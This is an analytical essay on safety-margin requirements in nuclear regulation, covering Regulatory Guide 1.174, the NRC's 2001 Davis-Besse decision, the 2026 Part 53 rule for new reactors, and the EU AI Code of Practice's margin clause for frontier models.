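A margin requirement can have three levels of strictness, and they lead to different decisions about the slower diesels, which let the fuel reach 2,230°F but add only 1 in 10 million to CDF.

If the margin is *an absolute veto*, the owner can't make the change, whatever the evidence. If it is *a separate test with a defined exception*, the change fails despite the low CDF, but the owner can ask for an exception on specified grounds, such as new tests showing that the cladding survives higher temperatures. If it is *a factor to be weighed*, reviewers can approve the change because the accident is so unlikely.

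The arguments are strongest against weighing the margin against the estimate, where a reviewer accepts a thinner margin if the estimate is lower. Below a certain level, a lower estimate adds little reassurance, as the small effect of going from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion showed. The reviewer could partly fix this by giving no further credit for estimates below a floor, such as 1 in a million. But an owner whose estimate reached the floor could still give up as much margin as the reviewer was willing to trade for it, and one undetected flaw could make both protections worthless.

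The arguments for independent margins don't justify refusing every waiver. People set the limits using fallible analysis, margins guard against only some mistakes, and keeping a margin can occasionally make a plant more dangerous. For example, if good tests show that fuel cladding is stronger than regulators thought, much of the reason for the old limit is gone.

If the regulator allows exceptions to the margin requirement, it has to base them on something other than the low risk estimate to keep the requirement independent. It could accept measurements of the load or the capacity that don't come from the risk model, or another safeguard that protects against the same unforeseen failures. It could also accept strong evidence that keeping the margin would do more harm than good. Because that evidence involves comparing risks, the regulator should ask how much of the comparison rests on data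 and how much on the model that the margin is there to check.

Someone other than the owner should also decide whether the exception applies. The NRC already takes a similar precaution with its numerical risk guidelines. Its reviewers can treat the boundaries as approximate, but owners who approve their own changes can't accept a result that exceeds them.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 is closest to a separate test with an exception. The NRC tells owners to ensure that a change meets every principle, although it also tells them to evaluate the change "in an integrated fashion", which sounds like weighing. Owners can request exemptions from the regulations. The guide says reactors should normally operate at "a prudent margin above adequate protection", but it doesn't define a sufficient margin, so reviewers can start weighing margin against risk without meaning to. If they accept a result 30 degrees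 below the limit because the accident is rare, they have used the risk estimate to waive part of the margin.

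## Davis-Besse: the principles and the risk estimate in one decision

In the fall of 2001, NRC staff had to decide whether the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio could keep running for a few months before anyone checked it for cracks. Using Regulatory Guide 1.174, they at first concluded that the plant failed four of the guide's five principles. They drafted an order to shut it down, but then let it run until February 2002.

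FirstEnergy owned the Davis-Besse reactor, on Lake Erie, at the time. The steel lid of the reactor vessel, called the head, was 18 feet across and about 6 inches thick. Dozens of vertical tubes, called nozzles, passed through it and housed the machinery that moves the control rods. They were made of a nickel alloy that tends to crack with age. A crack along the length of a nozzle lets coolant seep out, but a crack around the circumference is more dangerous because the nozzle can break off and shoot out of the head, leaving a hole two to four inches wide.

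In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks of the second kind. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse shut down for refueling at the end of March 2002. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later investigated how the NRC handled this request and published its findings in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

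### From a shutdown order to a compromise

The staff had good reason to expect cracks. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three had cracks around the circumference. FirstEnergy had not recently looked at all of its own nozzles. According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002), a report by critics of the NRC, the company's inspection in 2000 missed 24 of them because boric acid deposits were in the way. The reactor's coolant contains boric acid to help control the chain reaction, and a leak leaves it behind as a crust.

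In mid-September, the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met the first principle, compliance with regulations, but not the other four. The rules on inspecting the head did not require removing the insulation above it, so an owner could follow them without seeing every nozzle. The staff therefore could not be sure the plant had enough defense in depth, safety margin or monitoring. They also thought the estimated risk was very uncertain and close to an unacceptable level.

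The staff then drafted an order to shut the plant down by December 31. According to a letter published by NIRS, an antinuclear group, the draft repeated the finding that the plant complied with the inspection rules but failed to meet the other four principles.

At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16. Until then, it would run the reactor 7°F cooler to slow the cracking, put off maintenance on emergency pumps so that they stayed available, and assign an operator to a critical step in emergency cooling. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order.

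The precautions were weak, and one NRC official told GAO that they were "window dressing." FirstEnergy claimed that each one reduced the chance of core damage after a nozzle failure by 16 or 17 percent. But an NRC specialist calculated that the lower temperature would reduce a crack's growth by less than 2 of the 360 degrees around a nozzle. The "dedicated" operator turned out to have other duties.

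The staff's own view of the principles had hardly changed by then. The critics' report reproduces a slide from a staff briefing on November 30, after the compromise. The NRC did not publish its reasons for accepting the compromise until December 2002, and by that time its assessment was quite different:

| Principle | Staff view, mid-September 2001 | Staff briefing, November 30, 2001 | NRC evaluation, December 2002 |
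|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | Met | Probably not met, if someone inspected the plant | Met: past inspections followed the engineering code |
| Defense in depth | Not met | One of three barriers probably degraded | Met: all three barriers intact and reliable |
| Safety margins | Not met | Probably reduced | Met: even the largest cracks at similar reactors were far from causing a break |
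| Small increase in risk | Not met | Between 1.1 in a million and 1.3 in 10,000 per year | Met: about 5 in a million |
| Monitoring | Not met | None until the inspection | Not addressed |

GAO found no record of how the staff got from the third column to the fourth. It asked for the documents behind the decision and learned that nobody had kept notes of the key meetings, including the one where the agency made the decision. The NRC's inspector general had concluded in 2002 that the agency acted largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found nothing in the files to settle the matter.

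### Seven weeks of risk

The risk estimate had two parts. The staff estimated that a nozzle would crack and break off about once in 50 years, a frequency of 0.02 per year. FirstEnergy supplied the other figure, a probability of 0.0027, or about 1 in 370, that the resulting loss of coolant would damage the core. Multiplying them gives the increase in core damage frequency:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

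This is 5.4 in 100,000. The plant would run for only about seven weeks past the deadline, so the staff scaled the figure down:

0.000054 × 7/52 = 0.0000073

That is about 7 in a million, but the NRC reported 5 in a million. According to GAO, the staff had treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4 in a million, and the NRC said it then revised this to 5 to account for uncertainties. The difference between 5 and 7 doesn't matter much, because both count as small under Regulatory Guide 1.174. The more important dispute was whether the staff should have scaled the figure at all before comparing it with the guideline.

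GAO said they should not have. The guide sets its limits per reactor-year, and the NRC would not normally consider a request that raised CDF by more than 1 in 100,000. The estimated increase from the cracked nozzles was 5.4 in 100,000. The plant's existing CDF was between 4 and 6.6 in 100,000. At the higher value, the nozzles would have brought the total to 1.2 in 10,000, which also exceeds the guide's limit on total risk.

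In its formal reply, NRC (2004) called the yearly figure an intermediate step. That figure would be right only if the plant ran for a whole year without an inspection, which nobody had proposed. The agency averaged the added risk over the year, because otherwise running for seven weeks would look as risky as running for a year. It then compared the result, 5 in a million, with the guideline.

GAO's consultants, three engineering professors, replied that an analyst could make any risk look negligible by averaging it over enough time. They compared the NRC to a driver who goes 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage the rest of the time, and claims an average speed of 10 miles per hour.

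The yearly figure is the rate at which risk builds up while the plant runs, and the scaled figure is the total that builds up in seven weeks. The NRC was right that seven weeks of operation is less dangerous than a year of it. But the guideline was written for lasting changes to a plant, where an analyst doesn't have to choose between a rate and a total, and it gave the staff no clear way to treat a temporary danger.

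The NRC's guidance on relaxing a plant's operating limits did cap the total added probability of core damage. GAO took the cap to be 5 in 10 million, a tenth of the Davis-Besse estimate. The NRC objected that the cap applied only to decisions about how long equipment could be out of service. GAO conceded that the cap was not directly relevant, but had included it because an NRC official involved in the decision cited it.

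In 2001 the staff were less confident than the agency later became. The NRC's November 2001 draft note, *Status of the Staff's Review of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company's (FENOC's) Bulletin*, acknowledges that both the yearly figure and the total could exceed the normally acceptable guidelines. The staff still judged that running the plant until February posed no "undue risk" to the public, partly because its large containment made an early release unlikely.

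The range on the November 30 slide also undercuts the later claim that the risk was within the guideline. Its upper end, 1.3 in 10,000 per year, scales to about 1.7 in 100,000 over seven weeks, which exceeds the guideline even by the NRC's own method. The upper end was more than 100 times the lower, and the staff had no formal analysis of where the true value was likely to fall within the range. The consultants thought that such an analysis would have shown that the estimate was of questionable value.

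### What the estimate left out

FirstEnergy shut the plant down in mid-February and inspected the nozzles. Three were leaking through cracks along their length, and one of these had begun to crack around its circumference. This was about what the staff had predicted. In March, after clearing some 900 pounds of boric acid from the head, workers found an unforeseen cavity the size of a pineapple beside one of the nozzles.

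Leaking coolant had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel over an area of about 16.5 square inches, leaving only a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick to hold back the coolant. Engineers had designed the lining to resist corrosion, not pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. In a preliminary analysis in 2004, the NRC estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the shutdown. Running until FirstEnergy's original shutdown date at the end of March would have used up about six weeks of that time.

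The estimate covered only one way the head could fail, a nozzle breaking off. It left out corrosion of the steel around the nozzle, although the NRC had warned owners about boric acid corrosion in 1988, after two plants found it on their vessel heads. Escaping coolant usually turns to steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm, and the staff assumed that this was happening at Davis-Besse. In a 1994 internal memo, the NRC had recognized that a cracked nozzle could leak enough to corrode the head, but it had set the problem aside because analyses suggested that the damage would take at least six to nine years to become serious. FirstEnergy later concluded that the nozzle beside the cavity had probably leaked for six to eight years.

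The omission therefore differs from the unforeseen failures that are the hardest part of the case for independent margins. Analysts could have included corrosion, and GAO's consultants said they should have. The analysts left it out because they believed they knew the condition of the head.

### The 2005 reassessment

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), written after the agency learned the plant's real condition, puts the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000 over one year. That is six times the level at which the agency calls an event a "significant precursor" to an accident.

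That figure combines three faults that existed at the same time. The damaged head could have started an accident, and the other two faults could have disabled the equipment meant to stop it. Loose paint and other debris inside the containment, found in September 2002, could have clogged the intake that supplies the emergency pumps with spilled coolant. A design flaw found in October let debris damage the high-pressure pumps.

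The most important accident sequence starts with a large break in the head. The analysts put the chance of such a break during the year at 0.03, the chance that debris would then clog the intake at 0.2, and the chance that operators could not recover at 0.8:

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

This sequence accounts for most of the 6 in 1,000. Had the pumps and the intake been in normal condition, the damaged head would have added more than 1 in 10,000.

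Neither result is directly comparable with the 2001 estimate, and dividing 6 in 1,000 by 5 in a million would greatly exaggerate the staff's mistake. In 2001 the staff estimated the risk of one kind of failure over the next seven weeks, in a plant they had not inspected. In 2005 they analyzed a past year using damage they had measured, and the larger figure included two faults unrelated to the nozzles.

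The estimates of how often a nozzle would break off allow a fairer comparison. The staff put the frequency at 0.02 per year in 2001, and the 2005 analysis lowered it to about 0.01. But the 2005 analysis also put the chance of the head failing in any way during the year at about 0.2, mainly because of the cavity. The staff had overestimated the likelihood of the failure they modeled and missed one that was about twenty times as likely. Most of those failures would have been small breaks, which emergency cooling can handle more easily.

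The 2005 figures are uncertain too. They depend on experts' judgments of how fast the cavity had grown, and the combined result ranges from several in 1,000 to several in 100 depending on the assumptions about the clogged intake.

### The NRC's defense

The agency admitted that it should have caught the corrosion earlier, but it defended the decision to let the plant run until February. Meserve (2003), then the NRC's chairman, wrote on behalf of all five commissioners that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that the nozzles posed no significant safety concern over so short a period. He said that the inspection had proved them right, and that the order had been a precaution in case FirstEnergy could not justify a later date. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticize the staff for a cavity they didn't know about.

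In its reply to GAO, the NRC stood by its 2002 findings that margins and defense in depth were adequate, and added that a monitoring program was irrelevant to a six-week delay. It said its staff had understood from FirstEnergy that workers had cleaned the head during earlier shutdowns, and that inspectors would have found the same corrosion if the plant had shut down on December 31.

If the last point is right, the delay exposed the public to the weakened head for another seven weeks but did not cause the damage. The evidence on timing mostly supports the NRC. Its inspection team thought the corrosion had gone on for at least four years. A later analysis by the consulting firm Exponent concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, so a December inspection might have found much less damage. But according to the NRC, FirstEnergy had commissioned that analysis for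 a dispute with its insurer, and the analysis contradicted the company's own earlier findings.

The complaint about hindsight is fair about the cavity. GAO criticized the process and did not necessarily question the decision, given what the NRC knew at the time. But the staff had objected in September because nobody had properly inspected the nozzles, which they could know without foreseeing the cavity. The nozzles still had not been properly inspected when the staff dropped the order.

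The finding of adequate margin is harder to defend. The NRC had inferred the strength of the nozzles at Davis-Besse from cracks at other plants, and the inference held only if the steel around the nozzles was sound. The risk estimate depended on the same assumption, so the two tests were not independent in this case, and one mistake about the condition of the head made both results too favorable. The finding on defense in depth had the same weakness, since one of the three supposedly intact barriers had a hole down to the lining.

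The margin on coolant leakage misled the NRC in a similar way. The agency allowed up to 1 gallon per minute from unidentified sources. At Davis-Besse the rate had once been about 0.06, and after a repair in 1999 it stayed between 0.15 and 0.25. Boric acid was also clogging the filters on the radiation monitors, and workers had to clean the containment's air coolers 28 times in less than three years. Inspectors knew about all this but did not pursue it, partly because the leak rate was far below the limit. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of the limit, so staying well below it did not show whether the head was corroding.

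### When a principle is not met

GAO found that Regulatory Guide 1.174 didn't specify what the NRC should do about a plant that failed some of the principles, or whether any principle took precedence. One official who supported the compromise told GAO that the risk figure was acceptable and the margins were preserved. Another supported it but ignored the risk figure. A third wanted the plant shut down because the data on cracking were too poor to show that a nozzle was unlikely to break off.

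Part of the difficulty was that the NRC had written the guide for requests to change a plant's license. If a requested change fails a principle, the NRC can refuse it, and the plant keeps running under its existing rules. At Davis-Besse, continued operation was the danger, so enforcing the principles meant shutting down a running plant. The NRC had ordered an operating reactor to shut down only once before, in 1987, after it found operators asleep in the control room.

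The burden of proof therefore mattered a great deal. Davis-Besse's license prohibited any leak through the vessel or its nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager had agreed that leaks were likely. But the staff believed that they could not order a shutdown on those grounds without proof of a leak, and they could not get proof unless the plant shut down for an inspection. Meserve denied that the agency had demanded absolute proof before acting, and pointed out that the draft order rested on a different legal basis, the need for reasonable assurance of safety.

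The burden of proof matters for margins too. Nozzles that nobody has inspected fail the test if the owner has to show that the margin is sufficient, but pass if the regulator has to show that it is insufficient. In September the staff in effect put the burden on the owner, which would have led to an earlier inspection without anyone having to predict the corrosion. The NRC gave up most of that protection when it accepted an inference from other plants, because an estimate of an unmeasured margin can be as wrong as an estimate of a probability.

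Davis-Besse is one case, and people study it because it nearly ended badly. It doesn't show how often a stricter rule would have shut down sound reactors. It does suggest that a separate margin test needs a stated consequence for failing and a standard for what evidence counts as passing.

GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The agency replied that its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of cases, but it then developed a procedure, LIC-504, for risk-informed decisions about urgent problems that its other processes did not cover. It released LIC-504 for trial use in September 2005. According to GAO, the procedure includes guidelines for taking regulatory action and instructions for staff to document their analyses and explain the uncertainties to managers. The background section of the NRC's *NRR Office Instruction LIC-504, Revision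 4* cites GAO's recommendations on Davis-Besse. The agency issued a fifth revision, *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues*, in March 2020.

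## The 2026 rule for new reactors

The NRC wrote Regulatory Guide 1.174 for plants that already have a license. In March 2026 it finished a separate set of rules for new designs, Part 53 of its regulations. One paragraph prohibits developers from relying exclusively on a single safeguard, "no matter how robust," even if the estimated risk is low.

Congress ordered the new rules, Part 53, in a 2019 law. The older rules, Parts 50 and 52, were developed around large water-cooled reactors. The NRC finished Part 53 more than a year before the end-of-2027 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). In its announcement, the NRC (2026) promised that licensing would become faster, simpler and more cost-effective. Part 53 is optional, so developers can still apply under the older rules.

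### Three tests for a new design

The rule, *Part 53* (eCFR, 2026), sets a dose limit and a target for overall risk, and requires defense in depth.

The dose limit covers design-basis accidents. The applicant selects accidents that could cause a dose above the limit if nothing stopped them, and assumes that only safety-related equipment is available to respond. The analysis must "conservatively" show that a person at the boundary of the area the owner controls would not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in any two-hour period. This is the old deterministic approach, except that applicants have more freedom to choose the accidents.

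The risk target covers all the other events in the plant's safety analysis, from those that will probably happen during its life to very rare ones. In its responses to public comments, the NRC (2026) gives example frequencies of one in 10,000 years for an "unlikely" sequence and 5 in 10 million years for a "very unlikely" one. Part 53 doesn't set limits on CDF or LERF. The applicant proposes a "comprehensive risk metric" and a target, and the NRC decides whether they are acceptable. The health objectives in the Commission's safety goals are one acceptable choice.

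Applicants can calculate the risk with a PRA, another systematic method, or both. The NRC refused to accept worst-case calculations alone because pessimistic assumptions can hide which parts of a design matter most.

Some commenters worried that the metric would turn Part 53 into a risk-based rule and suggested renaming the metric a "comprehensive safety metric." The NRC kept the original name because it thought the new one could blur the line between risk-informed and deterministic frameworks. It also described the metric as only one part of its decision about whether a plant adequately protects the public.

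Section 53.250 requires defense in depth. An applicant must meet this requirement as well as the risk target, so a low risk estimate doesn't make up for a missing layer of defense.

### Section 53.250, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph (a) requires "appropriate" defense in depth to compensate for uncertainties in the safety analysis, enough to give reasonable assurance that the plant will meet the safety criteria throughout its life. The requirement follows the rationalist view of defense in depth.

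*Paragraph (b)* lists uncertainties that the applicant has to address:

- the state of knowledge and the quality of the models
- the ability of barriers to hold back radioactive material
- the reliability of equipment and staff
- the effectiveness of the plant's programs

One commenter found the list vague. The NRC replied that it wanted to name the well-known kinds of uncertainty without being too prescriptive.

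Paragraph (c) is closer to the structuralist view. It bars the safety analysis from relying only on one engineered design feature, one human action or one program to address the range of events other than design-basis accidents. It makes no exception for a feature whose performance is very well understood.

The paragraph resembles the single-failure criterion in the older rules, which required the plant in the earlier examples to survive the loss of one diesel generator, but it is less strict about individual components. According to the NRC's web page *Part 53*, the agency dropped the single-failure criterion for the new rule because the criterion doesn't explicitly account for how much a component matters to risk.

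Suppose a new reactor has one emergency cooling loop with one valve. If the valve sticks, enough heat still escapes through the vessel wall to protect the fuel. Meeting the single-failure criterion would require a second valve, but under paragraph (c) one can be enough because the analysis doesn't rely on the loop alone.

Conversely, Plant B can tolerate the loss of any one of its three pumps, but a slightly hotter room disables them all. Part 53 defines defense in depth as two or more "independent and redundant" layers, so a reviewer would have good reason to count the three pumps as a single layer.

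In the proposed rule, paragraph (c) omitted the word "exclusively", although the NRC had used it in the notice explaining the proposal. Without it, a reviewer could have objected whenever an analysis depended on any one feature, which would have brought back something like the single-failure criterion. The NRC added the word to match its explanation. An analysis can now rely mostly on one feature as long as it also relies on something else. Paragraph (c) doesn't specify how much the other safeguard has to contribute, so that depends on what the NRC considers "appropriate" under paragraph (a).

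The phrase "the range of" events is also open to interpretation. Read narrowly, it bars a developer from relying on one feature alone for every event, but might allow one feature to be the only protection against floods and another the only protection against fires. The definition of defense in depth supports a stricter reading, because it doesn't allow exclusive reliance on any single layer. When a commenter complained that paragraph (c) would cause problems for common events that release no radioactive material, the NRC replied that the commenter had misread it, but didn't explain how the paragraph applies to a single event.

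### The dispute over paragraph (c)

The NRC received 915 comments on the proposed Part 53, in 152 submissions. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, wanted to delete section 53.250. It pointed out that the older rules have no such section, and it cited a 2019 Commission decision about valves in a NuScale reactor. The institute read that decision as an instruction to staff not to apply deterministic criteria when risk insights showed they were unnecessary.

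Two other commenters wanted to keep paragraph (a) and delete the rest. They called paragraph (c) deterministic because it applies even when there is reasonable assurance that the applicant has already dealt with the uncertainty. One of them suggested moving the principle into guidance, which applicants would not have to follow. Another commenter called the section a remnant of the single-failure criterion and said it could conflict with the risk target.

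The NRC refused to delete any of it. It said the older rules achieve defense in depth by prescribing particular barriers, design criteria and accidents to analyze. Part 53 leaves most of these choices to the applicant. Without an explicit requirement, a developer could propose a plant that was very good at preventing accidents but had no way to limit the harm from one. The NRC also noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency and other bodies use similar concepts.

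This is a good reason to require defense in depth, but it doesn't fully answer the critics who were willing to keep paragraph (a). A better answer starts from Section 53.450, which directs applicants to use their risk analysis, together with other engineering methods, to evaluate whether their defense in depth is adequate. If paragraph (a) stood alone, applicants whose analysis missed a danger could also conclude from it that the plant needed no protection against that danger. Paragraph (c) requires a second safeguard regardless of the analysis's results.

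The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry, wanted to extend paragraph (c) to design-basis accidents. It argued that these accidents are more likely than the events the paragraph already covers, and so deserve at least as much protection. The NRC replied that design-basis accidents have a narrower purpose in Part 53 than in the older rules. Applicants use them to decide which equipment is safety-related and how well it must perform, and control the plant's overall risk by analyzing the other events too.

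Paragraph (c) narrows the gap in practice, because it covers the "unlikely" sequences from which the NRC expects applicants to derive design-basis accidents. A developer could rely on one safety-related system in the design-basis analysis of a pipe break, but would normally have to consider a similar break in the wider analysis and show that the plant didn't depend on that system alone.

The second safeguard can also cost less than the first. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes a new category of equipment that is not needed for design-basis accidents but contributes to defense in depth or otherwise matters to risk. This equipment must still be reliable enough for its job, but it doesn't automatically have to meet the full quality-assurance requirements for safety-related equipment.

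After the NRC issued the final rule, the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, took up the industry's complaint in *Part 53*. It called the rule a viable path for new reactors but only a hybrid of the old and new approaches. It thought a fully risk-informed rule would base defense in depth on uncertainty and risk insights, and that the limit on relying on any single feature reflected old assumptions about reactor design. It said the limit could force developers of reactors with strong inherent safety to add layers that made the plant more complex without materially changing the risk.

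The institute also complained that the NRC had not clearly defined "safe enough." Applicants can propose their own risk targets, but the institute expected most to use the existing safety goals to avoid trouble. Responding to commenters who raised the same concern, the NRC denied that the goals would become requirements in practice. If the institute is right that the risk test is unclear, the case for a separate test is somewhat stronger, because the public would otherwise depend on a target that each applicant helps to choose.

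### Layers without a general margin requirement

One of the commenters who wanted to delete paragraph (c) argued that existing guidance, including Regulatory Guide 1.174, was sufficient. The NRC said that Part 53 uses a similar decision-making process, but that the guide was "not directly applicable" because it is meant for evaluating changes within the older, mostly prescriptive framework.

The guide's test for sufficient margins is based partly on the plant's existing safety analysis. A new design has no approved analysis to compare with, so the NRC would have had to define "sufficient" in some other way, which it didn't do. The safety criteria and the design and analysis requirements in Part 53 include no general rule that margins be sufficient, and section 53.250 doesn't mention margins.

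The Nuclear Energy Institute had proposed that, if the NRC kept the section, paragraph (c) should say that defense in depth "may include increased safety margin and redundant layers of protection." This would have replaced a prohibition with a list of options, and a developer could have chosen margin instead of a second layer. The NRC kept the prohibition but didn't discuss the part about margins in its reply.

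Under paragraph (c), a single feature cannot be the only protection, "no matter how robust" it is. A robust feature is roughly one with a lot of margin, so no amount of margin in one feature is enough by itself. Part 53 therefore requires layers of protection regardless of the margins or the risk estimate.

Section 53.470 of the proposed rule did cover margins, but for a different purpose. It would have let a developer adopt stricter safety criteria than the rule required in exchange for more freedom in running or locating the plant. For example, a developer might show that an accident would expose people nearby to less than 1 rem over 30 days, and use that result to justify building closer to a town. The developer would then have had to maintain the margin.

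The idea drew objections from both sides. The Nuclear Energy Institute feared that the NRC would use it to impose stricter criteria. *Section 53.470 Thoughts* (2024), a public comment, asked why an owner who could accept tighter limits shouldn't just operate within them, and objected that owners would not need NRC approval before using the extra freedom. The NRC deleted the section and told applicants to build any stricter criteria into their risk analysis instead.

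The NRC's web page on Part 53 likewise uses the phrase "leveraging safety margins," which treats margin as something a developer can use to gain flexibility rather than as a requirement in itself.

Part 53 still includes safety margins. The conservative analysis of design-basis accidents provides some, and safety-related equipment must follow accepted engineering codes where these apply. Owners can also meet the requirements for preventing an accidental chain reaction by keeping a fixed margin for stored fuel, instead of using a specialized detection system. A chain reaction can sustain itself when each fission causes an average of one new fission. The owner must show that this average stays below 0.95 in the most dangerous storage conditions, at a 95 percent probability and a 95 percent confidence level. The owner must keep the 0.05 margin in addition to accounting for uncertainty, and can't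 reduce it by showing that an accident is rare.

Part 53 has nothing this specific for most accidents. A design with two independent layers that each had little room for error could still pass if it met the dose limit and the risk target.

### A reactor that shuts itself down

Some new reactors rely on physical effects instead of the machinery used in older ones. In many designs, the chain reaction slows as the fuel gets hotter, even if no control rod moves. Engineers call this an inherent characteristic. It needs no electricity or operator, so developers can reasonably ask why they should pay for a backup.

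Suppose a small reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years. Its developer relies entirely on this property to stop the chain reaction before the fuel is damaged, and estimates that it will fail to do so one time in a million:

0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.0000001 per year

This is one accident in 10 million years. If the NRC has accepted a target of one in a million years, the plant meets it by a factor of ten. If the worst dose in its design-basis analysis is 2 rem, the plant also passes the dose test.

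Paragraph (c) is harder to apply because it forbids exclusive reliance on a single "engineered design feature," and a law of physics is arguably not engineered. Part 53 defines "design features" to include the inherent characteristics of equipment, but it doesn't define "engineered design feature." The NRC said only that the phrase doesn't preclude "the possible crediting of inherent characteristics." This doesn't settle whether a developer may rely exclusively on an inherent characteristic, because a developer can credit one without relying on it exclusively.

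The Union of Concerned Scientists had asked the NRC to prohibit developers from relying on an inherent characteristic alone unless tests showed it to be at least as reliable as an engineered safety feature. The NRC said it agreed with this limit but didn't add it to the rule. It pointed to paragraphs (a) and (b), and to a separate requirement that developers demonstrate each feature's performance through analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of these. A developer could in principle satisfy the wording of that requirement with analysis alone.

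The reactor will most likely need a second safeguard. Even if the property falls outside paragraph (c), paragraph (a) requires defense in depth, which Part 53 defines as at least two layers. The developer could argue that other parts of the plant, such as a strong building around the reactor, provide the second layer. Nobody will know how strictly the NRC applies the two-layer requirement until it rules on a real design.

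The developer could also add a tank of neutron-absorbing liquid, with its own sensors and valves, to stop the chain reaction. If the tank works 99 times out of 100, independently of the fuel's behavior, the estimated accident frequency falls from one in 10 million years to one in a billion years. The plant had already met its target, so the Breakthrough Institute could fairly say that the tank adds complexity without materially changing the estimated risk.

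But suppose a manufacturing error changes the composition of the fuel, so that the property fails once in 100 times instead of once in a million:

| | Accidents per year if the estimate is right | Accidents per year if the fuel is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0.0000001 | 0.001 |
| Backup that works 99% of the time | 0.000000001 | 0.00001 |
| Backup that works 50% of the time | 0.00000005 | 0.0005 |

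With faulty fuel and no backup, the plant has an accident about once in 1,000 years, a thousand times its target frequency. The good backup cuts this to once in 100,000 years, still ten times the target. The poor backup only halves the frequency, yet it might be enough to avoid "exclusive" reliance. To reject it, the NRC would have to judge under paragraph (a) that it didn't provide appropriate defense in depth.

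A temperature margin would help with some versions of the same error. Suppose the original analysis predicts a peak fuel temperature of 2,300°F, and the fuel fails at 2,900°F. If the error raises the peak to 2,700°F, the fuel survives without any backup. If it raises the peak to 3,000°F, the margin is too small, and only the tank can prevent an accident. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's wording, a developer could have offered the 600°F margin instead of the tank.

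The argument for a backup is weaker if the property is well tested. A demonstration reactor could show how the fuel behaves when cooling stops. Later in 2026, the NRC issued another rule that makes it easier to use earlier Energy Department or War Department authorizations of such reactors in a commercial application. But a successful test of one batch of fuel doesn't rule out a manufacturing error in the next. A backup also adds problems, such as valves that leak or open at the wrong time, and the developer should count these.

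If the developer still thinks the tank is pointless, it can ask for an exemption. The NRC may grant one if it poses no undue risk and there are special circumstances, for example if following the rule isn't necessary to achieve its purpose. The developer would argue that section 53.250 exists to compensate for uncertainty and that the developer's tests have already removed most of that uncertainty. The NRC rejected nearly the same argument when commenters asked it to delete paragraph (c). How strict the rule is in practice therefore depends on whether the agency accepts a low risk estimate as a reason for an exemption.

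The developer may soon have another option. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let applicants under the older rules depart from the general design criteria without an exemption. The single-failure criterion is in the same appendix as those criteria. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the proposal as possibly the most consequential in a generation. The NRC's summary also mentions conforming changes to Part 53, but its list of major provisions doesn't include section 53.250. If the proposed change and section 53.250 both stay as they are, a developer who wants to rely on one very good safeguard might find it easier to apply under the older rules than under the new ones.

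## What AI rules and company frameworks say about margins

No agency licenses advanced AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. The companies that build them mostly follow safety frameworks they write themselves. One European document requires a safety margin but leaves the size of the margin to the company.

That document is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The relevant chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers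 to test and secure these models.

### The European clause

A company that signs the Code divides each risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. For example, a tier for biological weapons might begin where a model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin" that takes three kinds of uncertainty into account:

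- *The source of the risk.* The model may become more capable after the company has tested it.
- *The assessment.* Testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been wrong in the past.
- *The safeguards.* Someone may get around them or switch them off.

The margin must also be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code gives no number or formula.

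Suppose a tier begins at a score of 50 percent on some test, and a model scores 38. One company assumes that better prompting could add 8 points and further training another 5, which brings the score to 51, so it treats the model as having reached the tier. A second company with the same model assumes 5 points and 3 points, gets 46, and concludes that the model is below the tier. Both companies added a margin, but the result depends on their guesses about their own errors. Under a rule that models must score at least 20 points below the tier, both would have reached the same answer.

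In reactor terms, the model's ability is the load, the start of the tier is the limit, and the ability at which serious harm would follow is the capacity. A regulator sets the limit for a reactor, but under the Code the company sets its own, so it controls how far the limit is from both the load and the capacity.

The company can also express its risk estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", but the margin between one word and another is hard to quantify.

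### Who decides whether the margin is enough

Under the Code, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it finds that the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, it can't go ahead until it has fixed the problem. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The Code therefore states a consequence for failing, which Regulatory Guide 1.174 lacked at Davis-Besse, but it sets no standard for how much margin is enough to pass.

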